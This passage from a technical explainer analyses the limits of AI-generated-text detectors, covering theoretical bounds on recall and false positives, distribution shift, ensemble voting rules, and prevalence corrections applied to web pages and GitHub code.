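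The total variation distance between AI text and human text is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. It is 0 if AI and humans produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its recall minus its false-positive rate can't exceed this distance. If the distance were 0.3, no detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could have a recall above 31%.

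This limit also applies to ensembles. Each base detector scores the text, and the combination rule computes a verdict from those scores, so the ensemble is a single function of the text. Adding detectors can bring the ensemble closer to the limit but not past it.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this reasoning to universities, where students write differently and the assessor doesn't know how a particular student writes. Suppose that a share s of students write in a way that is within distance δ of AI text. For each of these students, a detector with recall r must have a false-positive rate of at least r − δ. Other students' false-positive rates can't be below zero, so

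average false-positive rate ≥ s × (r − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05, and the detector has 80% recall. It must flag at least 75% of those students' honest work, which makes the average false-positive rate at least 7.5%. If 10,000 students each submit one honest essay, the detector would falsely flag at least about 750.

A second bound applies if the university sets a maximum false-positive rate α for every individual student. Let δ* be the distance between AI text and the student whose writing is closest to it. Then

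recall ≤ α + δ*

If each student's false positive rate is capped at 1% and one student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from a language model's, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. This cap is much stricter than a cap on the average rate, because one student who writes like a language model limits the recall for everyone.

Garland's third bound applies to groups, such as students writing in a second language. A detector's average false-positive rate for a group must be at least its recall minus the distance between AI text and the group's pooled writing.

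If student writing closely overlapped with AI writing, detectors would also have to make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors just meet the first bound, each with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 7.5%. If their errors were independent, flagging a text only when both detectors flag it would give a recall of 64% and a false-positive rate of 0.56%. But at a recall of 64%, the bound requires a false-positive rate of at least 5.9%, so the correlation between their false positives would have to be at least about 0.77.

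### How close human writing is to AI text

The bounds are mathematically sound, but how much they restrict real detectors depends on distances that nobody has measured. Garland says the figures in the examples are illustrative and that theory alone can't supply the true values.

Garland does argue that they are plausible, partly because detectors in the 2023 study misclassified 61% of TOEFL essays. Those errors don't establish that the essays were close to AI text, since a better detector might have told them apart. Garland acknowledges that a classifier's failure doesn't prove that the distance is small, although an accuracy of a on equal numbers of human and AI texts does prove that it is at least 2a − 1.

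The paper also cites estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for the distance between human text as a whole and text from GPT-3 models, and infers that distances below 0.1 are plausible for some students. This inference is weak because, as the paper's appendix notes, the distance for pooled writing can't exceed the average distance for individual writers. Every student's style could be quite unlike AI text even if the mixture of all their styles resembled it.

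Results from good detectors suggest much less overlap, at least on some kinds of writing. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram caught 97.8% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 and flagged none of the older human ones. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate goes up to 0.19%. Even at that rate, Garland's first bound would imply that at most about 0.2% of the human passages came from writers within 0.05 of Claude's text, compared with 10% in the university example.

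Those passages aren't student essays, however, and Garland expects more overlap on narrow tasks, such as a 500-word summary of an article, because they leave both students and language models less freedom. The overlap also depends on the prompt, which may be why Pangram missed more passages in Epoch AI's test when the model had an author's work to imitate.

Garland therefore recommends measuring false-positive rates directly. A university would run the detector on work known to be written by humans, separately for each group of students and type of assignment, and restrict its use wherever the rate is too high. This shows how often the detector would falsely flag those students, but not the distance.

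### Evidence from outside the text

The bounds cover verdicts based on a single text. Drafts, an edit history or an oral examination give the assessor more evidence. The assessor may then be able to tell two identical essays apart because only one student can explain the argument and show how it developed. The relevant distance is then between honest and dishonest cases on all the evidence together, which is at least as large as the distance for the text alone and may be much larger.

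Suppose a university questions every student whose essay the detector flags. Honest students fail to explain their work satisfactorily 5% of the time, and students who submitted AI essays fail 90% of the time. These rates don't depend on how the essay is written. In Garland's example, the detector's false-positive rate would drop from 7.5% to about 0.4%, or from 750 false findings among 10,000 honest students to 38. Recall would drop from 80% to 72%. An ensemble that used only the text would have to flag at least 6.7% of honest essays to reach the same recall.

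Earlier writing by the same student also helps, because the assessor can compare the essay with that student's usual style rather than with every style a student might have. Several new samples help too. Garland cites a result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows as 1/δ², so halving the distance δ roughly quadruples the number. A watermark instead changes the AI text itself so that it is further from anything a person would write.

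A second reader who doesn't know the author's other work can judge only the text of the essay, as the software does. That reader may be suspicious of the same formulaic phrases that led the software to flag it.

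## When the content differs from the tuning data

The formulas for combining detectors use each detector's recall and false-positive rate, which testers measure on a particular set of texts or images. A university or website then applies the ensemble to other content, where those rates may differ. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Precision depends on recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence, all of which can change after tuning.

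### How far the error rates move

Visokay and colleagues set the thresholds of open Pangram and Binoculars so that each flagged 1% of the English human texts in a benchmark. They then ran both detectors on web pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag was a false positive.

| Web pages from before 2022 | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
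| – on .com domains | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| – on .gov domains | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| – on .edu domains | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| – on the most heavily linked domains | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Bilingual pages | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the bilingual pages, which contain English and at least one other language. The researchers had used a threshold tuned on purely English texts. Binoculars had almost the same false-positive rate on bilingual pages as on English-only ones.

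The effect on an ensemble depends on how it combines its detectors' results. On bilingual pages, an "any" rule over these two detectors would flag at least 28.5% of human work, while an "all" rule would flag at most 2.8%. On .edu pages, the detector with the lower overall false-positive rate has the higher rate of the two.

Recall can also be lower in use than in testing. Open Pangram's developer trained it on part of a benchmark called EditLens. The detector's recall on fully AI-generated English text was 0.899 when Visokay and colleagues included the rest of EditLens in their test data, and 0.725 when they left it out. The higher figure mostly reflects how well the detector recognises texts like those in its training data.

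New generators lower recall further. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested the commercial detector Pangram after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Pangram labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's texts as AI-generated or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models.

Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues took a published method that estimates the share of AI-written sentences from word frequencies and trained it on scientific abstracts from 2010. It estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero. Ten years of change in scientific vocabulary could easily produce such an error.

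Combining detectors by vote doesn't help if most of them have badly placed thresholds. Park and colleagues ran four simple statistical detectors, based on entropy, likelihood and word ranks, on manuscripts by non-native speakers of English. For the manuscripts that editors later changed most, each of the four flagged at least 99.6% of the original versions, although people had written all of them. Binoculars flagged 0.1%. Even requiring all four simple detectors to agree would have flagged about 99% of these originals.

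### What the changes do to precision

The next table starts with open Pangram's benchmark figures on a balanced sample and replaces them one at a time with more realistic ones. The prevalence figures are Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026. The calculation assumes that a recall of 72.5% holds on the web, which nobody has measured directly.

| Situation | Recall | False-positive rate | Prevalence | Precision |
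|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, half AI text | 89.9% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Recall without EditLens | 72.5% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| False positives as on English-only pages | 72.5% | 4.5% | 50% | 94% |
| Prevalence as on English-only pages | 72.5% | 4.5% | 32.8% | 89% |
| Bilingual pages | 72.5% | 28.5% | 20.2% | 39% |

With lower recall, the detector misses more than a quarter of the AI pages instead of a tenth, but this barely affects precision. Precision falls mainly because the false-positive rate rises. On bilingual pages, six in ten flags would be wrong.

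Lower prevalence similarly reduces the precision of ensembles. On Ali's balanced set of images, the "any" rule over three classifiers had a precision of 82% and the "at least two" rule 98%. At 5% prevalence, the same error rates would give precisions of about 20% and 69%.

Prevalence also affects detectors that report a probability. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a hypothetical instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" and explains that such a figure depends on the prevalence in the calibration data. If 98% is correct for a collection in which half the texts are AI-generated, the odds are 49 to 1. In a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays, the same evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. At 1% prevalence, the probability is 33%.

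### A learned ensemble on new texts

Li and colleagues tested how well FIBER, their ensemble of Fast-DetectGPT and 13 other detectors, transfers to different content. They fitted it on their whole benchmark, then applied it to 812 human and 900 AI texts from another collection, which covered news, stories and answers to medical questions. These AI texts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older than the models in the benchmark.

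On the original benchmark, FIBER had an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.600 for Fast-DetectGPT alone. On the new texts, FIBER had an AUC of 0.889, compared with 0.922 for Fast-DetectGPT alone. The 13 extra detectors improved the ranking of texts like those FIBER was tuned on but worsened it for the new texts.

The table compares accuracy on the two collections. The false-positive rates follow from the published precision and recall.

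| Method | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, new texts | Recall, new texts | False-positive rate, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 58.3% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 9.8% |
| FIBER-Stream | 60.6% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 11.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 58.7% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 12.7% |
| FIBER | 62.0% | 82.7% | 76.8% | 10.7% |
| Majority voting | 60.4% | 79.3% | 71.6% | 12.1% |
| Weighted voting | 59.7% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 15.4% |

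Every method in the table did better on the new texts, probably because older models are easier to detect. But the ensembles lost their advantage over single detectors, and Binoculars alone had the highest accuracy of all the methods.

Weighted voting did worst of the six. Its strength on the original texts was a low false-positive rate of 7%, but that rate doubled on the new texts. It caught fewer AI texts than majority voting and flagged more human ones, so the learned weights worked worse than equal weights.

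The detectors' individual results may explain this. DetectGPT was the most accurate single detector on the original texts but one of the weakest on the new ones, while Binoculars improved relative to the others. Entropy flagged 55% of the new AI texts and 77% of the new human ones, so a flag from it was evidence of human writing. Weighted voting would have counted that flag as evidence of AI if Entropy's results on the original texts had given it any weight.

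The test has two weaknesses. Its new texts come from the study that introduced Fast-DetectGPT, and this choice may favour that method. Li and colleagues also used the test labels to choose thresholds for methods with continuous scores, while methods that give only yes-or-no answers kept their original decisions. This could exaggerate Binoculars and FIBER's lead over voting. The AUC figures don't depend on a threshold, so they are better evidence that FIBER transferred worse than the detector at its centre.

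### Why more fitted numbers mean more to go wrong

Fast-DetectGPT needs labelled examples only to set its threshold. If the content changes, that threshold may be too high or too low, but the detector can still be good at ranking AI-written text above human-written text.

Weighted voting needs 14 weights and an intercept, plus a threshold for each detector. FIBER needs a threshold for each of its 13 voting detectors, plus about 200 fitted numbers. One of the fitted numbers is the share of AI texts, four describe the Fast-DetectGPT scores of human and AI texts, 65 describe the detectors' abilities, and 130 describe the difficulty of human and AI texts. All of these affect the ranking, so any of them can make it worse when the content changes.

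With 32,000 labelled texts, Li and colleagues could estimate most of these numbers accurately, but only for texts of that kind. More examples from the same benchmark would not have made the numbers correct for the new texts, so this problem differs from overfitting.

Errors also multiply when an ensemble combines evidence. Suppose two conditionally independent detectors each had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% during tuning. If both flag a text, the ensemble multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 40 for each detector, or 1,600 in total. If both false-positive rates have since risen to 6% and recall is unchanged, the correct total is only about 178. The ensemble therefore overstates the evidence from each detector threefold and the combined evidence ninefold.

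FIBER-Stream reduces the problem by re-estimating some of its parameters from the new, unlabeled texts. It starts with a guess at how the Fast-DetectGPT scores of human and AI texts are distributed. It uses that guess and the other detectors' votes to calculate each text's probability of being AI-generated. It then refits the two distributions, weighting each text by its probability, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

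FIBER-Stream, which refits on unlabelled texts, had an AUC of 0.911 on the new texts, closing two-thirds of the gap between FIBER and Fast-DetectGPT. On the original benchmark, where the content hadn't changed, it did slightly worse than FIBER, with 0.647 against 0.664.

### Correcting a count for detector errors

Estimating how much of a collection is AI-generated doesn't require knowing which items are. The share of flagged items is a poor estimate by itself, but a simple formula can correct it if the detector's error rates are known.

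Let q be the flagged share, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The flagged items consist of the AI items that the detector catches and the human items that it wrongly flags:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) uses it to estimate how many arXiv papers were AI-generated. The paper estimates f from papers from 2020 to 2022 and sets r to 1, assuming that the detector catches every AI-generated paper. If the detector misses some, the estimate is too low.

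The correction is only as good as the two rates. For small mistakes in them,

error in p ≈ −[(1 − p) × error in f + p × error in r] / (r − f)

When AI content is rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. A small difference between r and f magnifies both mistakes.

### AI code on GitHub

Wang and colleagues ran their code cascade on files that developers changed in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects between 2022 and mid-2025. They reported the uncorrected flagged share as the rate of AI use. In their own test, the cascade had a recall of 0.722 and a calculated false-positive rate of 0.286. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with those rates gives very different results.

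| Files | Flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| C# | 45.4% | 38% |
| Core program logic | 34.5% | 13% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |
| Test code | 22.3% | −15% |
| Configuration and data | 9.7% | −44% |

A negative share is impossible. If the cascade flags AI code at least as often as human code, the false-positive rate can't exceed the flagged share. It must therefore be at most 25.4% on these Java files and 9.7% on the configuration and data files, both below the 28.6% from the test.

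The test data make such a mismatch likely. The human files date from 2010 or earlier, so they can't include TypeScript, which Microsoft released in 2012. They also exclude configuration files. The AI files were written entirely by models, while many of the GitHub files probably mix human and AI work.

The positive estimates are no more reliable than the negative ones. The corrected share for TypeScript would be 49% if the false-positive rate on TypeScript were 20%, and 17% if it were 40%. The 39% figure follows from the test error rates, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much of the TypeScript was written by AI.

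Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. For languages such as C, Rust and Java, the flagged share peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It fell to about 19% in early 2023 and later settled near 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to developers' caution and the recovery to better tools. Some developers already used GitHub Copilot in 2022, so the peak may partly reflect AI code, but a change in the kinds of files developers edited could produce the same pattern. A flagged share of 30% corresponds to 3% AI code if the false-positive rate is 28.6%, but to 21% if the false-positive rate is 19%.

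Wang and colleagues say they chose not to analyze their detector's errors extensively, and they suggest that later work measure how those errors affect their conclusions. A good start would be to run the detector on code from the same projects in 2020 or earlier, separately for each language and file type. The share flagged in each group would directly estimate its false-positive rate.

Researchers sometimes replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it applies the correction to a classifier that detects similar pairs of points in different reviewers' reports. The replacement makes sense when chance alone pushes an estimate slightly below zero. For the GitHub data, it would hide a clear sign that the error rates are wrong.

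The same paper shows how to account for uncertainty in the rates. It estimates recall from 70 labelled pairs and the false-positive rate from 94. The researchers drew new samples of papers and new values for both rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and used the spread of the results as a confidence interval. This interval covers chance errors in the rates, but not the possibility that the rates differ between the labelled pairs and the full set of 65,704, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

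### Estimating AI text on the web with two detectors

Visokay and colleagues treat the flags from open Pangram and Binoculars as separate measurements rather than combining them into one verdict. Both flags measure whether a page contains AI text, which nobody can observe.

A simplified version shows what a second measurement adds. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of pages that each detector flags, and q₁₂ the share that both flag. If the detectors are conditionally independent and pages from before 2022 give their false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, the prevalence is

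p = 1 / (1 + (q₁₂ − q₁q₂) / ((q₁ − f₁)(q₂ − f₂)))

This formula doesn't need either detector's recall, because it uses the overlap between their flags instead. But it relies heavily on the detectors being conditionally independent. Suppose 24% of pages contain AI text, the recalls are 72.0% and 72.7%, and the false-positive rates are 4.5% and 3%. If the detectors' misses had the correlation of 0.27 that Visokay and colleagues found on one benchmark, the formula would give about 21.5% instead of 24%. The formula also becomes unstable when the share of pages a detector flags is barely above its false-positive rate, because the denominator is then close to zero.

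The full model divides the pages into groups by language, length, type of domain and how heavily other sites link to the domain. It estimates false-positive rates from pages collected before 2022 and recall from labelled benchmarks. It allows both rates to shift once after 2021, and weights the groups by their share of the web. For August 2026, it estimates that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% credible interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

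That interval assumes that the model describes the drift correctly. Visokay and colleagues tried several other versions:

| How error rates can change after 2021 | Estimate for August 2026 |
|---|---|
| One shift (the reported model) | 23.6% |
| One shift, with other choices in the model | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| No change | 27.7% |
| Gradual drift in the false-positive rate (small pilot) | 9% to 22% |

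The version without drift fits the data much worse, which is good evidence that the error rates did change. But the pilot shows that more flags after 2021 could mean either more AI text or more false positives, and the data alone can't fully separate the two. The headline figure of 24% therefore depends on the assumption that the false-positive rate changed once and then stayed constant.

Binoculars is a weaker check than its benchmark results suggest. It caught between 34% and 73% of the AI texts in the benchmarks, but in the latest web data it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged. In the model, Binoculars has a recall of about 5% on web pages for the period before 2022, barely above its false-positive rate. The estimate depends mainly on open Pangram.

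Even so, modelling the error rates is clearly better than reporting the share of pages flagged, especially for groups with very different false-positive rates. The estimate for English-only pages stayed between 32% and 34% in every version of the model that allowed one shift and a trend over time. Only open Pangram scored the pages without English, and the estimate for those ranged from 13% to 18%.

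### Recognising drift

A change in the flagged share is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show the cause. A publisher can learn more by keeping a set of texts known to be human, of the kind it receives, and running the ensemble on them regularly. The same version should always give the same result on the same texts, so a different result indicates that a vendor has changed its product. To detect changes in the content, the publisher has to keep adding new human texts.

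Recall needs a similar check with fresh AI texts whenever a widely used model appears, because a detector's age is a poor guide to its recall. Nakajima and Mizuno found that a detector trained only on GPT-4 rewrites caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and later OpenAI models. But a detector trained on an early version of Alibaba's Qwen still caught 86% of the rewrites by the latest version.

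The check should include older models too. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If a developer replaces old training examples with new ones, the detector could miss text from older models that people still use.

A change in how often an ensemble's detectors agree can be another sign of drift. If two detectors used to flag many of the same items and now rarely do, the error rates of at least one have probably changed, or the mix of content has. Detectors can also agree and be wrong, as when both miss a new model's texts and classify them as human.

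### Tuning the ensemble again

The first step is to reset the thresholds using human-written text from the source the ensemble will check, such as text from before 2022. A web publisher could use its own old pages, with separate thresholds for English-only and bilingual pages if it has enough of each. The publisher should then measure recall on text from current models, generated with the kinds of prompts people are likely to use.

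The tester should tune the final verdict as well as the individual detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno's "any" rule combined 23 detectors, one for each model version. With each detector set to a false-positive rate of 1%, the rule caught 98.6% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the hardest model to detect, but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. When they set the threshold for the ensemble as a whole, its false-positive rate fell to around 1% and its median recall across the models was still 99.3%, but it missed one in six of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

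They also trained a single detector on rewrites by all 23 models. It flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, twice as many as the retuned ensemble missed. At a similar false-positive rate, separate detectors did better on the hardest model, provided that one of them was trained on that model's output. Before they added the Muse-Glimmer detector, the "any" rule missed 17.8% of those rewrites even without the stricter threshold.

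If the new content affects an ensemble's detectors by different amounts, any learned weights need refitting along with the threshold. Refitting the weights requires recent examples known to be human or AI. If those are scarce, equal weights or the best single detector may be safer, as the transfer test suggests.

Human text from before 2022 becomes less representative of current human writing every year, because vocabulary and topics change and people may adopt phrases from the AI text they read. Ren and colleagues point out that verified recent human writing is expensive, because someone may have to pay writers and make sure they don't use AI.

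Their alternative is to adapt to the unlabelled texts that a detector receives. One version starts with a set of known human texts and a mixed batch of new ones. It searches for a classifier that labels all the known texts as human, but as few of the new texts as possible. If AI texts in the batch share a style that the human texts lack, the classifier can detect it without labels showing which texts are AI-generated.

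Ren and colleagues tested this approach on AI text that they had rewritten to avoid detection. Pangram caught 27.0% of it, and the adaptive method caught 93.3%. The method needs a large enough batch with a fairly consistent style of AI writing, so it suits a journal with thousands of submissions better than a teacher with one suspicious essay. It can also misclassify human writing as AI if human writing has changed since the known human texts were written. In that case, Ren and colleagues start from known AI texts instead, which works only if the AI writing has stayed the same.
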